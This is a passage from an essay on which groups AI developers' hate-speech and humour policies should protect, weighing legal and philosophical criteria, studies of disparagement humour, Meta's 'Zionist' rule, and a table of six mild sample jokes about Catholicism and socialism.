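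He lists about thirty candidates for protection, taken from laws, university codes and website rules around the world, plus a few of his own. Tasmania's anti-discrimination law covers breastfeeding, and some American universities protect veterans. Penn State University's harassment policy includes political affiliation, which none of the AI developers lists.

### Five ways to choose

Brown distinguishes five approaches to the question. One is to argue from consistency, that the law should treat similar groups alike. British courts counted Jews as a racial group but not Muslims, so before 2006 a court could convict a Muslim cleric of stirring up racial hatred against Jews but could not convict a rabbi of the same offence against Muslims. This was a strong complaint, but Parliament could have met it by either repealing the offence or extending it. Consistency requires the same treatment for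 both groups but doesn't determine what that treatment should be. Similarly, a developer whose model jokes about Christians but refuses to joke about Muslims could make it consistent by allowing both kinds of joke or refusing both.

Under the practical approach, lawmakers look for evidence that people stir up hatred against a group and that a new offence would lead to some convictions. In 2007 the British government accepted such evidence for gay people, citing extremist groups and song lyrics. A year later it found too little evidence for transgender people. This approach at least avoids banning things that nobody does. But evidence may be missing because nobody collected it, and a group that wants protection could end up hoping for a rise in hatred so that researchers notice. The prospect of convictions also doesn't justify a law. Brown imagines a sign in a field warning that anyone who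 throws stones at it will be prosecuted. The sign might well lead to convictions, but they wouldn't be a reason to put it up.

Brown calls an approach formal if it is based on features of the trait itself, such as whether people chose it. Protecting people for traits they didn't choose fits the common intuition that people shouldn't suffer for something they can't help. Brown thinks this intuition works poorly when applied to particular traits, and that even a clear distinction between traits would need a further argument to show why it matters.

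The functional approach Brown describes chooses which groups to list based on the law's purpose. If a hate speech law exists to reduce violence and discrimination, it should cover the groups whom hate speech exposes to them. A major advantage is that every group is listed for a reason. However, a law can have several purposes. One meant to keep the peace might have to cover social class, as Italy's criminal code once did, while one meant to show minorities that they are valued would not. A strict functionalist would also have to replace broad traits with specific groups. If hatred of Muslims proved more dangerous than hatred of other believers, the law should name Muslims instead of religion, and Parliament would have to amend it whenever the danger shifted to other groups. The groups left out would resent this, and Brown suspects that their resentment could produce more hate speech.

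The democratic approach gives weight to what people have asked for and voted for. Muslim leaders had long pressed British home secretaries for an offence of stirring up religious hatred, and the government finally got it through after winning the 2005 election. This gave the law some legitimacy. On the other hand, people who like stirring up hatred also have votes, and a majority can ignore a minority. (An AI developer has no electorate. The nearest it can come is to consult its users or to borrow a list from a legislature.)

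Brown concludes that lawmakers need all five approaches, mixed according to the law, the trait and the context. This is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't tell a developer whether to protect goths. His remark that different kinds of law may need different lists is more useful. Brown writes about incitement, where the danger is that an audience will turn against a group. A joke can do that too, but it also hurts its targets directly, so a criterion that fails for incitement may work better for mockery.

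### Traits that people can't change

In the parliamentary debate on religious hatred, the Conservative politician Dominic Grieve argued that religion had a weaker claim to protection than race, partly because "race is immutable". The idea is that people can escape hatred of their religion by leaving it, but cannot escape hatred of their race.

Brown has several replies. People change their gender presentation, and few would want to withdraw protection from transgender people for that reason. A believer who leaves her religion can lose her family, friends and home, and she may not escape hatred by leaving, because people who hate Muslims may still see her as a Muslim. Even if she would lose nothing by leaving, being religious would still be a permissible way to live. Brown says the demand that believers convert to escape hatred is like the idea that women who wear revealing clothes forfeit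 protection from harassment.

The word "immutable" also combines two ideas. *But some groups are more equal than others* (2011), a paper on the definition of discrimination, distinguishes being unable to get rid of a trait from not being responsible for acquiring it. One man may drive recklessly, crash and become incurably disabled, while another becomes disabled through no fault of his own and declines a therapy that would cure him. Protection based on whether people can change would cover only the reckless driver, while protection based on how they acquired the trait would cover only the other man. Surely nobody wants a model that will mock one of them and not the other.

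Both versions of the immutability test also protect too many groups. They would cover people whose birth years have the same digit sum, since nobody can change that. Height is nearly as fixed, yet OpenAI wants its model to roast a short professor about it, so immutability can't be the whole reason for OpenAI's list. Both versions also leave out religious converts, who chose their faith and could choose again.

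The paper's deeper objection is that immutability isn't what makes discrimination wrong. When an employer rejects a Black applicant because of her race, she can complain that race has nothing to do with the job. Her complaint would be just as strong if a pill could change skin colour. Conversely, a baseball team may fairly prefer a left-handed pitcher, although handedness is very hard to change.

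A more careful version of the criterion asks whether anyone may fairly expect people to change a trait, rather than whether they can, a test also used in asylum law. On this version, a trait earns protection if it is central to a person's sense of who she is. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh thinks that people draw meaning from their religion or nationality, but not to the same degree from living in California, joining a Rotary club or having a middle-class job. Brown is less sure that attachments of the second kind matter less. He mentions the supporters of Liverpool football club, many of whom were outraged in 1989 when *The Sun* accused drunken fans of attacking rescue workers during the Hillsborough stadium disaster. He also imagines a woman who spent much of her youth around the women's peace camp at Greenham Common and still belongs to feminist and environmental organisations. Giving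 up her politics could be nearly as great a loss for her as giving up a religion is for a believer.

How central a group is to its members' lives varies from person to person, but a rule has to cover the whole group. One Catholic builds her life around the faith, while another would like to be rid of the guilt it left him with, so a rule that follows the majority will be wrong about some members. Going purely by importance could also lead a developer to odd priorities. In the ratings that Hamilton and colleagues published, families and close friends mattered far more to their members than social categories such as women and Jews did, so the developer would have to restrict jokes about families before jokes about women or Jews.

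Brown also doubts that centrality matters for incitement, since a beating is just as bad if the attacker picked his victim for a trait she cares little about. But he grants that defamation is more likely to damage people's self-worth when it concerns a central trait. Mockery resembles defamation in this respect, so the case for considering centrality is stronger in a rule about jokes than in the laws Brown discusses. A centrality test favours Catholics, committed socialists and many goths. Chess players as a group fail the test because most play casually, although a grandmaster would easily pass it.

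### Socially salient groups

Green-eyed people can't change their eye colour, but hardly anyone treats them differently because of it. This suggests that a group's claim to protection depends on how other people treat its members rather than on the trait itself. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen makes social salience part of his definition of group discrimination. In this sense, one person discriminates against another if he treats her worse than he treats, or would treat, somebody else, and does so because he believes that she, unlike the other person, belongs to a group that is salient "across a wide range of social contexts". An employer with a quirky preference for green-eyed applicants treats the rest worse, but this isn't group discrimination because people without green eyes aren't a socially salient group.

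Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) leaves salience out of the definition of discrimination. On his account, a person discriminates when he treats someone less favourably because of how he regards her with respect to a trait of any kind. The worst cases are wrong because they disrespect the victim as a person. Such disrespect may be more common when the trait is salient, but an employer can also despise people for having brown eyes.

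*But some groups are more equal than others* calls it arbitrary to limit protection to predetermined groups, and suggests that the limit itself looks like discrimination against the groups it excludes. If an employer fires one woman because her first name has three syllables and another because she is Muslim, it isn't obvious why the first has suffered a lesser wrong.

The usual answer is that harms add up. The legal theorist Larry Alexander points out that if only one employer insists on red hair, blondes and brunettes have little reason to lower their expectations of life, but if many employers did, they might stop trying. Paul Woodruff compares discrimination to walking on the grass, which does damage only if enough people make a habit of it.

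The paper raises two objections to this answer. First, a single quirky act could devastate an unusually vulnerable person and do more harm than many ordinary acts of racism. Second, if harm grows gradually as people repeat an act, no single repetition turns a lot of harmless acts into a wrong. One person who crosses a lawn, for example, damages it very slightly, even if nobody can see the damage. The paper still accepts that discrimination against salient groups tends to be worse, and notes that Lippert-Rasmussen himself claims only this tendency.

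This objection seems right about definitions, but it is much weaker against a policy. Policy writers have to decide in advance about a huge number of requests, and they can base those decisions on a tendency. The woman with the three-syllable name is still protected, because rules against harassing individuals cover her without any list of groups.

A model also differs from a quirky employer because it repeats the same behavior with many users. If it were willing to mock people with three-syllable names, it would do so for everyone who asked, and the small harms could add up. In practice, almost nobody would ask, because the trait means nothing to them. Users tend to request jokes about groups that are salient in their society, which is a good practical reason for a developer to worry about those groups first.

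The test cases rank quite differently on salience than on centrality. Party affiliation scores high in the United States, where many people judge a new neighbour by a yard sign. Catholics score lower there than they would have in 1900, and much lower than they would in Northern Ireland. Strangers recognise goths at once, although a goth can avoid this for the day by dressing plainly for work. Chess players are not salient anywhere, except perhaps at school. But salience measures only how much a label matters, so it also counts the rich and the powerful.

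### Past mistreatment and present disadvantage

To make constitutional law take account of power, the American legal scholar Owen Fiss argued in *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (1976) that courts should give special protection to "specially disadvantaged groups", with Black Americans as his main example. People see such a group as a group regardless of any particular law, and its members' identity and wellbeing are tied to how the group fares. It has long been at the bottom of society and has little political power to defend itself. Google's test for adding traits to its list, "systemic discrimination or marginalization", is similar.

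Deborah Hellman connects disadvantage with "demeans", the word OpenAI uses in its rule. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), she argues that drawing distinctions between people is wrong when it demeans some of them. To demean people is to treat them as having lower moral worth, from a position that gives the treatment some force. A boss could demean an employee with words that might only be rude if he said them to her. For this reason, Hellman pays special attention to traits with a "history of mistreatment or current social disadvantage". A law that burdened people whose last names begin with A would be foolish, but it couldn't return them to a lower social status, because they have never had one.

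On this view, a scornful joke about Muslims might demean them in a country where the same joke about Presbyterians would only annoy its targets. A rule against demeaning language about "religion" in general hides this difference. Hellman doesn't limit demeaning treatment to groups with such a history, but she says that other distinctions need more help from the context to demean. Her account therefore supports extra caution about some groups, but not a closed list of protected groups.

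Hellman's phrase joins past mistreatment and present disadvantage with "or," so a group can qualify on either ground alone. American mobs burned Catholic churches in the 1840s, but the country has since elected two Catholic presidents. Catholics there qualify because of their history, though mostly not because of their present position. American socialists lost jobs to the blacklists of the 1950s, and may or may not count as disadvantaged now, depending on whether one looks at a university or a county election. Somebody has to decide how long past mistreatment counts, and the answer for one country will be wrong for another.

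Legislatures that take disadvantage seriously sometimes protect only the more vulnerable group. In Brown's survey, New South Wales protected homosexuality, while Tasmania protected every sexual orientation. Laws like New South Wales's identify more accurately who is in danger, but they depend on lawmakers' guesses about vulnerability, which can be wrong. Brown cites a study by the communication researcher Laura Leets, who thought Jews in the United States might respond more assertively to hate speech than gay people did, because Jews had a more secure place in society. She found no significant difference.

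Among the test cases, the two parties' voters have the weakest claim to protection based on disadvantage. Each side is badly outnumbered in some places, but together they run the country. Goths sometimes face harassment, but nobody has kept them out of housing or public office on a large scale. Chess players are not disadvantaged as a group.

### What jokes do to the people who read them

The criteria so far are all ways of guessing whom ridicule will hurt. Psychologists have tried to measure part of the harm directly by testing whether people treat a group worse after reading jokes about it.

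In 2002, Christian Crandall, Amy Eshleman and Laurie O'Brien published seven studies with 1,504 participants. They compared how acceptable people thought it was to dislike each of 105 groups with how much people said they disliked them. The correlation was 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. Participants' reactions to hostile jokes followed the same norms. McDonald and Crandall (2015) write in *Social norms and social influence* that reported prejudices map "almost perfectly" onto what is socially appropriate. Norms can also make a prejudice respectable. Few people feel they ought to hide a dislike of racists, and Sommers et al. (2006), citing the 2002 studies, observe that "racist" is one of the labels people find most repellent.

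A correlation of 0.96 is very high, but it compares averages across groups, and individuals vary far more than averages do. It also can't measure how much prejudice people conceal. White and Crandall (2022) describe a model in which people have genuine prejudices but suppress them because of social norms and institutional rules, until something seems to justify expressing them. In 2004 Thomas Ford and Mark Ferguson proposed that jokes can have this effect. A joke is a cue to stop being serious, and someone who already dislikes the target may take it as a sign that the usual rule against showing that dislike doesn't apply.

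If this is right, jokes should matter most for groups that society is divided about. People already feel free to treat terrorists badly, so a joke about terrorists gives them no new permission. Many Americans have hostile feelings toward Muslims or gay people that they think they ought to hide, and a joke might make them feel free to show those feelings.

Psychologists tested this in three experiments. In one, 101 non-Muslim Americans imagined working in a clothing shop where colleagues exchanged neutral jokes, jokes that included two about Muslims, or serious remarks with the same message. The participants then read about a manager who kept a new Muslim employee in the stockroom because she wore a burqa, and said how bad they would feel if they had done the same. In another, 205 people played a prison warden and decided how much access Muslim or terrorist prisoners should have to things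 like showers, books and family visits. In the most realistic experiment, 162 white heterosexual students at Western Carolina University divided $21,600 of budget cuts among student organisations, believing that the university would consider their advice. One of the organisations was a gay and lesbian association for half of the students and, for the other half, a "Southern Heritage" association devoted to the advancement of white people.

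The table shows how closely participants' treatment of the target followed their prejudice against it. A figure of 0.61 means that when prejudice rises by one standard deviation, the outcome rises by 0.61 standard deviations. A positive figure in the budget rows, or a negative figure in any other row, means that more prejudiced people were harsher.

| What participants decided | After jokes about the target | After other disparaging material | After neutral jokes |
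|---|---|---|---|
| How bad they would feel about sidelining a Muslim colleague | −0.63 | −0.17 (serious anti-Muslim remarks) | −0.07 |
| Access for Muslim prisoners | −0.68 | −0.62 (jokes about terrorists) | −0.36 |
| Access for terrorist prisoners | 0.12 | −0.12 (jokes about Muslims) | −0.13 |
| Cuts to the gay and lesbian association | 0.61 | 0.13 (jokes about racists) | 0.10 |
| Cuts to the "Southern Heritage" association | 0.30 | −0.12 (jokes about gay people) | 0.12 |

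Jokes about Muslims and gay people strengthened the link between participants' prejudice and how they treated those groups. In the shop experiment, serious remarks with the same content did not, which suggests that the humour made the difference. The jokes affected people who were already hostile but didn't make tolerant people prejudiced. In the prison and budget experiments, they had no detectable effect on participants as a whole.

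The evidence that jokes about terrorists and racists are harmless is weaker. The budget experiment had only about 27 students in each of its six conditions, so a nonsignificant figure of 0.30 does not prove that the effect was zero. In the prison experiment, nearly everyone detested terrorists (an average of 7.92 on a nine-point scale), so there was little variation in prejudice for a joke to act on. The experimenters also believed that jokes change what people think others will tolerate, but in the shop experiment the jokes did not significantly change the link between prejudice and those perceptions.

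Other studies support this result, with exceptions. The shop experiment copied a 2001 study by Ford, Wentzel and Lorion, who found that sexist men felt less bad about imagined sexist remarks after reading sexist jokes. But James Olson, Gregory Maio and Karen Hobden reported in 1999 that disparaging jokes about men and lawyers had no reliable effect on stereotypes or attitudes. This fits the theory if society is not divided about men and lawyers, but it also fits the simpler view that reading a few jokes doesn't do much. The experiments measured only what happened within minutes, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

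Even if the theory is correct, it would be a strange basis for a policy, because it gives the least protection to the groups that society hates most openly. Most Americans once regarded contempt for gay people as normal, and in the 1950s the same experiment might well have found that jokes about them released no further prejudice. By 2011, when 56% of Americans told Gallup that homosexuality was morally acceptable, attitudes were divided enough for jokes to have an effect. A developer who followed the measurements would have started to protect gay people only when they had begun to gain acceptance. The measurements also leave out the harm that jokes do to their targets, which most people would think of first.

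### Where the criteria disagree

None of the experiments used the test cases in this table, so the last column is a guess based on the theory. The entries describe the United States today, and some would change elsewhere.

| Target | Too central to give up | Socially salient | Mistreated or disadvantaged | Jokes likely to release hidden prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholics | For the devout | Weakly | Mainly in the past | Possibly |
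| Republican and Democratic voters | For the committed | Strongly | No | Probably not, since people show their dislike openly |
| Socialists | For the committed | Somewhat | Mainly in the past | Probably not |
| Environmental activists | For the committed | When others recognise them | Not as a rule | Probably not |
| Goths | Often | Yes, by their appearance | Somewhat | Unclear |
| Chess players | Rarely | No | No | No |

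Salience and disadvantage differ most as criteria when applied to groups defined by how people vote. A developer who cares about salience should protect these groups from mockery, but one who cares about disadvantage should not. The experiments seem to support using disadvantage, but only because Americans feel free to insult each other's politics, and it's doubtful that this is a reason for an AI to do the same.

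Every developer's list of protected groups includes Catholics, but their claim is weak on every criterion except centrality. Brown's consistency argument may support them better. If a model won't demean Muslims or Jews for their religion, Catholics can reasonably ask for the same treatment, even if they need it less. On this argument, religion is a protected category because of the believers in most danger, and other believers benefit too.

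Goths have a stronger claim to protection than chess players in three of the four columns. This gives a model some reason to be more careful with goths, but hardly enough to refuse a gentle joke about wearing black in August.

The Catholic Church, the two parties, Catholicism and socialism are missing from the table because centrality, salience and disadvantage apply to people. A church has no sense of self that a joke could hurt. But the prison experiment is a reason for caution, because jokes about terrorists made prejudiced participants harsher towards Muslims, whom the jokes never mentioned. A joke about the Vatican might similarly make people who dislike Catholics treat them more harshly. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Catholics have a far closer connection to the Vatican than Muslims have to terrorism.

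## Telling mockery of people from mockery of beliefs and institutions

Few policies would forbid jokes about the Vatican, even if the jokes make some people harsher towards Catholics. Most rules on hateful speech let comedians ridicule a creed, an ideology or an institution, but not demean the people attached to it for who they are. Britain's law against stirring up religious hatred, for example, protects "ridicule, insult or abuse of particular religions" and of their followers' beliefs and practices. A pamphleteer can therefore call the Mass absurd, but he commits an offence if he publishes threats intended to make people hate those who attend it.

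Ridicule of creeds and institutions can be useful, since doctrines can be false and bishops can abuse their office. *Righteous Blasphemy*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, defends blasphemous cartoons and jokes as a way to stop zealots from taking over the state. It is much harder to think of a comparable use for contempt towards ordinary parishioners.

### Standing and hurt feelings

The best-known defence of the distinction is in legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). He starts from dignity, by which he means a person's basic standing in society as someone others treat as an equal. People rely on this standing whenever they walk into a shop or apply for a job, and they keep it only while others generally respect it.

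Group libel attacks this standing by connecting a shared characteristic with something that would disgrace anybody. It can be a factual claim, such as that Muslims support terrorism, or a comparison to animals, as in an agitator's posters in Leamington Spa in the 1970s that depicted Black Britons as apes. It can also be a sign that reads "Christians only", which Waldron counts as a libel apart from the discrimination it announces. Group libel may explain OpenAI's two roommate advertisements better than relevance or contempt did, because "No white people" has the form of the signs that once turned away Black and Jewish customers, while "No parents" has no such history.

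Waldron points out that libel law protects people's reputation, not their feelings, and he applies the same limit to groups. A published claim that all Muslims are terrorists attacks the standing of every Muslim, so the law may forbid it. A cartoon of Muhammad as a terrorist might hurt many Muslims more, but their civic dignity "stands separately from the status of their beliefs". Waldron admits that hurt feelings usually accompany both kinds of attack and that the two are hard to separate, but he denies that the feelings justify the law.

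*The Harm in Hate Speech*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes Waldron's remark that hatred is relevant as a possible effect of speech, not as its motive. His account is therefore easy to apply to language models, whose jokes can demean people whether or not the models can hate anyone.

He also explains why American governments and churches lost the legal protection that he wants for minorities. In 1798 the federal government prosecuted its critics because it was weak enough to fear them, but it has since grown strong enough to ignore them. Christianity lost its protection when people came to regard religion as a private matter. The equal standing of minorities, by contrast, is "a recent and fragile achievement". On this reasoning, the Catholic Church and the Republican Party don't need the protection, and perhaps American Catholics don't either.

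### Dworkin's defence of ridicule

Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, thought that the law should not protect people from ridicule either. His essay "The Right to Ridicule" appeared in *The New York Review of Books* in March 2006, after the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* printed cartoons of Muhammad and protests turned violent. Dworkin argued that a law is legitimate only if its opponents were free to speak against it. A minority that wants a law against job discrimination must therefore let bigots oppose that law in their own way, including by mocking the minority. Nobody can ask the bigots to make the same point politely, because ridicule loses its meaning when rephrased.

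Dworkin made no exception for religion. He argued that if a country wants to stop its police from singling out people who look Muslim for searches, it must let opponents of the ban claim, in cartoons or otherwise, that Islam is committed to terrorism, however misguided that claim is.

Waldron and Dworkin agree that the law should tolerate mockery of beliefs. Waldron found it offensive to keep republishing the Danish cartoons, but thought the law should tolerate them as a twisted contribution to a live debate. They disagree about mockery of people, because Waldron holds that citizens owe one another a basic respect that the law may enforce. Dworkin answers in *Reply to Jeremy Waldron* that only the government owes everyone equal concern. As an atheist, he was deeply offended by the popular view that atheists can't be trusted, but he accepted that others had a right to hold him in contempt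 and to say so.

Both were writing about criminal law, which differs from a developer's policy. *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech* separates the legal concept of hate speech from an ordinary one, which includes lawful speech that people condemn or that platforms remove. When a model declines to write a joke, the user isn't punished and can still write it himself, so Dworkin's argument about legitimate laws mostly doesn't apply. Dworkin himself thought that British and most American newspapers were right not to reprint the cartoons.

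His remark about rephrasing still applies. If a user asks for a satirical song about the medieval sale of indulgences and the model writes a balanced paragraph on the subject, it has refused the request, not written a milder version of the song.

### When the creed is part of the self

Some believers would not accept a distinction between mocking them and mocking their religion. In *Religious Reason and Secular Affect*, the anthropologist Saba Mahmood argued that the debate about blasphemy and free speech misunderstood the moral injury caused by the Danish cartoons of Muhammad. On her account, many devout Muslims have an intimate relationship with Muhammad and try to make his conduct their own, so an insult to him wounds them personally. Urbanski (2022), in *Is Secularism Too Western?*, thinks this is probably true of some Muslims and compares their reaction with disputes over offensive pictures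 of the Virgin Mary in Eastern Europe.

Ridicule of a creed can also affect its followers' standing in society, which Waldron wants to protect. The Nation's *The Right to Be Offended* reported that the cartoons added to Muslims' "sense of alienation and vulnerability", which is a complaint about their place in European society. A Muslim in Copenhagen may reasonably suspect that a drawing of Muhammad as a bomber is a comment on Muslims like him as well as on the religion's founder.

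These are good reasons to take the injury seriously, but they don't provide a workable rule. A lifelong socialist could say that mockery of socialism hurts her just as personally, and nobody else could check whether it does. Each creed's adherents would then decide which jokes others may tell about it, which is what Dworkin feared. Mahmood herself questioned whether the law could deal with the kind of injury she described.

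Her argument is stronger when the speaker directs the mockery at particular listeners. Waldron notes that deliberately causing this sort of distress may be wrong in other settings, such as the abuse of detainees. A model might write jokes about the Koran for a stand-up routine but decline to write them for a user who plans to send one to a Muslim colleague every morning.

### A practice and not a religion

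OpenAI relies on a version of the distinction in an example about conversion therapy, which tries to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity. A user asks for a short paragraph arguing that the practice is outdated and harmful, and OpenAI would treat a refusal as a violation. In the approved answer, the model writes that major medical bodies have found no scientific basis for the practice and have linked it to anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts. The model adds that it is criticising "the practice itself" and is not condemning any religion or group.

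This is an easy case because the critic has medical evidence and the user wants an argument instead of a joke. OpenAI explains that models may criticise pseudo-scientific practices. That doesn't settle how a model may treat transubstantiation, the Catholic teaching that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ, because no medical body could test it.

The disclaimer is also less useful than it looks. A comedian who ended every joke about exorcism by saying he respected all religions would lose his audience. If a model wrote a paragraph about how gullible Catholics are, adding the same disclaimer would not make it any less demeaning.

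Some practices are so closely tied to a group that mocking the practice also mocks the group. Someone who writes contemptuous jokes about gay sex can't seriously claim to have criticised only a practice. Waldron faced this difficulty in a Canadian case about an advertisement that cited Bible passages against homosexuality. The appeal court treated the advertisement as part of a continuing public debate, and Waldron agreed. But he conceded that his position might seem "a grudging sort of toleration", which respects gay people while leaving their relationships open to attack.

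### From the belief to the believer

*Offence and Defence* (2012), a post on the Canadian legal blog Double Aspect, identifies a more general problem with Waldron's distinction. It argues that anyone who calls a belief absurd also suggests that its holders are the kind of people who believe absurd things. The post compares this to claiming that members of some race have low IQs, which Waldron would surely count as hate speech.

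The comparison goes too far. Nearly everyone holds a few beliefs that others find absurd, often because of their upbringing, and a person can hold one and still be a good engineer. A claim about IQ, by contrast, is about a person's general abilities. Still, the objection does apply to one common type of joke, which uses the belief only as proof that the believers are stupid.

Anti-Catholic writers used to do much the same thing, using a Catholic belief to question whether Catholics could be good citizens. According to the post, they started from a real doctrine, the pope's supremacy in religious matters, and concluded that Catholics were loyal to a foreign ruler and not to their own country.

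Confusing the two can also turn a rule that protects people into one that protects an institution. In 1952 the US Supreme Court upheld Joseph Beauharnais's conviction under an Illinois law against defaming groups of citizens. He had distributed a leaflet accusing Black people of rape and robbery. The law was meant to protect vulnerable people, but Waldron mentions in a footnote that the authorities had earlier used it to prosecute Jehovah's Witnesses, a small and unpopular sect, for bitter attacks on the Catholic Church.

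Sentences of the form "Xs are Y" make this distinction harder to draw because they leave open how many Xs the speaker means. People accept that ducks lay eggs, although only female ducks do. "Catholics oppose contraception" is a fair summary of the Church's teaching, even though many Catholics ignore that teaching. "Catholics are hypocrites about contraception" could be a joke about the gap between what the Church teaches and what Catholics do, or it could mean that Catholics are dishonest people. A prejudiced speaker can keep repeating such a sentence however many honest Catholics he meets, because exceptions don't refute it.

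Forbidding generalisations about a group's members wouldn't be enough. Dworkin lists sentences that he thinks people really use to inspire hatred. One is that all Muslims are terrorists whom others should shun. Another is "Islam has contributed nothing of value to the world's culture," which is about a religion and its history, so a rule that protects only people would allow it.

Waldron's political example shows the opposite danger. He thinks it is fine to call the policies of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, dangerous and irresponsible, but that publishing a claim that its politicians are dishonest would be "a scurrilous attack" on their dignity. Applied to comedy, this standard would rule out a large share of jokes about politicians. It also fits badly with Waldron's observation that Beauharnais's targets, unlike public officials, had not taken on "the burden of office".

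### Meta's rule on "Zionist"

Speakers can also disguise mockery of a protected group by using a proxy term, a word for a belief, place or habit that refers to the group. "Mackerel snapper", an old American insult for Catholics, literally describes someone who eats fish. It has hardly any other use, so a moderator who knows the expression can treat it as a slur. "Zionist" is much harder to judge, because many people use it literally for a supporter of Zionism, the movement for a Jewish state.

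Meta's general policy is to treat a proxy term for a group as if the speaker had named it. For years it applied this policy to "Zionist" in only two situations. The first was when a post compared Zionists to rats, a familiar image from antisemitic propaganda. The second was when the context made clear that the word meant Jews, as in a post that mentions Jews celebrating Passover and then expresses hatred of "those Zionists".

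In July 2024, after consulting 145 outside experts and organisations, the company widened the rule. Meta's *Update from the Policy Forum on our approach to ‘Zionist’* (2024) adds five kinds of attack that Meta will remove unless they are explicitly about the political movement:

- claims that Zionists run the world or control the media
- comparisons to pigs, filth or vermin
- calls for physical harm
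- denials of existence
- mockery of Zionists for having a disease

Under this rule, what the speaker says about Zionists matters more than the word itself. For example, antisemites have long accused Jews of controlling the press, but owning newspapers has nothing to do with Zionism as a political programme. An accusation that fits the old prejudice but not the ideology is good evidence that the speaker means Jews. The item on physical harm needs a different justification, because a call to attack people would be just as bad if the speaker did mean supporters of a political movement.

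Meta found sharply divided opinions when it consulted people about the rule, and reactions to it were also divided. The American Jewish Committee (2024) welcomed the rule, saying that people often use "Zionist" as code for Jews and that the vast majority of Jews identify as Zionists. 7amleh (2024), a Palestinian digital rights organisation, objected together with Jewish Voice for Peace and other groups. They expected the rule to restrict criticism of Zionism by encouraging people to confuse a political ideology with Jewish or Israeli identity.

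The Committee's second argument would support a much broader rule than Meta's, because if most Jews are Zionists, any harsh remark about Zionists applies to most Jews, whatever the speaker meant. But an overlap between two groups doesn't turn the name of one into a name for the other. For example, most Black Americans vote for Democrats, but that doesn't make a joke about Democrats a joke about Black people.

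7amleh's worry is most serious when people use the word "Zionist" to talk about what Israel does. Meta was unsure about the sentence "Zionists are war criminals." Its policy prohibited comparing a protected group to criminals, but Meta had found that speakers often use a nationality to mean a government or an army, as in "the Americans". It therefore referred several cases about such comparisons to its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its moderation decisions.

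Enforcement is another weak point. The National (2024) questioned whether automated moderation could distinguish hate speech from legitimate criticism of political movements, and Meta conceded that its reviewers and software often have limited context. In January 2025 Meta replaced its hate speech policy with the more permissive Hateful Conduct standard, and it is unclear how far the company still applies the 2024 conditions.

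A language model's task is easier than Meta's in one respect, because the model writes the text and can avoid words with a double meaning, while Meta has to work out what a stranger meant by a post. If a user asks for jokes about Zionists, the model could write about a Zionist congress where every delegate founds a new faction, and leave out any joke about who owns the television stations. OpenAI's rule on hateful content has no clause on proxy terms, so its models must infer this approach from the general ban on demeaning language.

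### Six jokes

Catholicism and socialism each have an organisation and adherents. The jokes below are about equally mild, which makes the effect of changing the target easier to see.

| Target | Joke | What the joke mocks |
|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | God already knows everything you've done, but you still have to come in on Saturday and tell him. | The doctrine of confession |
| The Catholic Church | The Church took about 350 years to admit that Galileo was right, so expect an answer about the car park around 2380. | A slow institution |
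| Catholics | Catholics will believe anything if the man saying it has a tall enough hat. | Believers, as gullible |
| Socialism | Under socialism everybody owns the bakery and nobody has any bread. | An economic theory |
| A socialist party | The party held a unity conference and came out as three parties. | A quarrelsome organisation |
| Socialists | Socialists will share anything, provided it's yours. | Adherents, as hypocrites |

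Any rule that protects only people would allow the four jokes about creeds and organisations. Such a rule might not allow the joke about hats, which depends on Catholics being gullible. That joke would work just as well about Anglicans, whose bishops also wear tall hats, while the joke about confession would make no sense about Quakers. Swapping the creed is a useful check, but it isn't decisive, because the joke about sharing needs socialism to make sense and still mocks socialists.

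Meta's policy treats these two jokes about people differently. In its 2024 announcement, the company said it would remove a post calling people of some religion stupid but allow one calling supporters of a political movement stupid. Waldron's argument doesn't obviously support this distinction. He would probably allow both jokes, because neither would lead anyone to shun Catholics or socialists.

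### Why companies list religion and not politics

A good argument for treating religion differently from politics is that other people assign a person's religion in a way they seldom assign politics. In an old joke from Northern Ireland, a man tells a stranger that he is an atheist, and the stranger asks whether he is a Catholic atheist or a Protestant atheist. Others assign him a religion from his surname and school, whatever he thinks about God. This fits Waldron's account of libels that attach to a characteristic "more or less ascriptively", which means regardless of what the person has chosen.

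Another argument for allowing mockery of political groups is that politics is about what everyone will have to do. Socialists want to change other people's taxes, so those people should be free to laugh at them. The argument also applies to bishops when they campaign for laws on abortion and marriage that would bind people of every faith. This is a reason to protect parishioners from mockery, but not the bishops' campaign.

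A developer that expanded its list would also have to decide where to stop. Sager discusses a similar problem in American law in *Solving Religious Liberty*. If religion means whatever plays a fundamental role in someone's life, then committed racism could qualify, and governments could no longer try to educate people out of it. A developer that added political belief to its list would have to explain why its model may still mock neo-Nazis. Leaving political belief off the list avoids that question but doesn't provide a principled answer, because some religious sects also teach racism.

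A developer who protects religious groups because religion is central to people's lives has no good reason to leave out committed socialists. Some legal systems protect political opinion or philosophical belief. Distinguishing people from beliefs also partly answers the worry about free debate, because a policy could protect socialists from demeaning jokes and still allow ridicule of socialism and every socialist party.

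Protecting political groups from mockery would restrict political satire more than it sounds, because so much of it consists of generalisations about voters. Religious comedy is similarly restricted when a model won't joke about Catholics, but fewer public decisions depend on it. This difference, and the fact that others assign people a religion, seem enough to justify treating religious and political groups differently in most democracies today. They would not have been enough in Mao's China, where officials gave families political labels such as "landlord" and children inherited them.

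## Parties, movements and subcultures

"Republicans" can mean the party organisation or its tens of millions of ordinary supporters, so an AI policy that leaves politics off its list of protected traits still doesn't settle how a model should handle a request for jokes about them. Party officials choose the platform and can drop a position that embarrasses them, so they can fairly expect ridicule for keeping it. An ordinary voter chooses only whether to vote for the party, and may do so reluctantly.

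The same distinction applies to the Catholic Church and Catholics. It is harder to maintain in politics because many voters take an attack on their party as an attack on themselves, and their opponents often mean it that way.

### Party as a social identity

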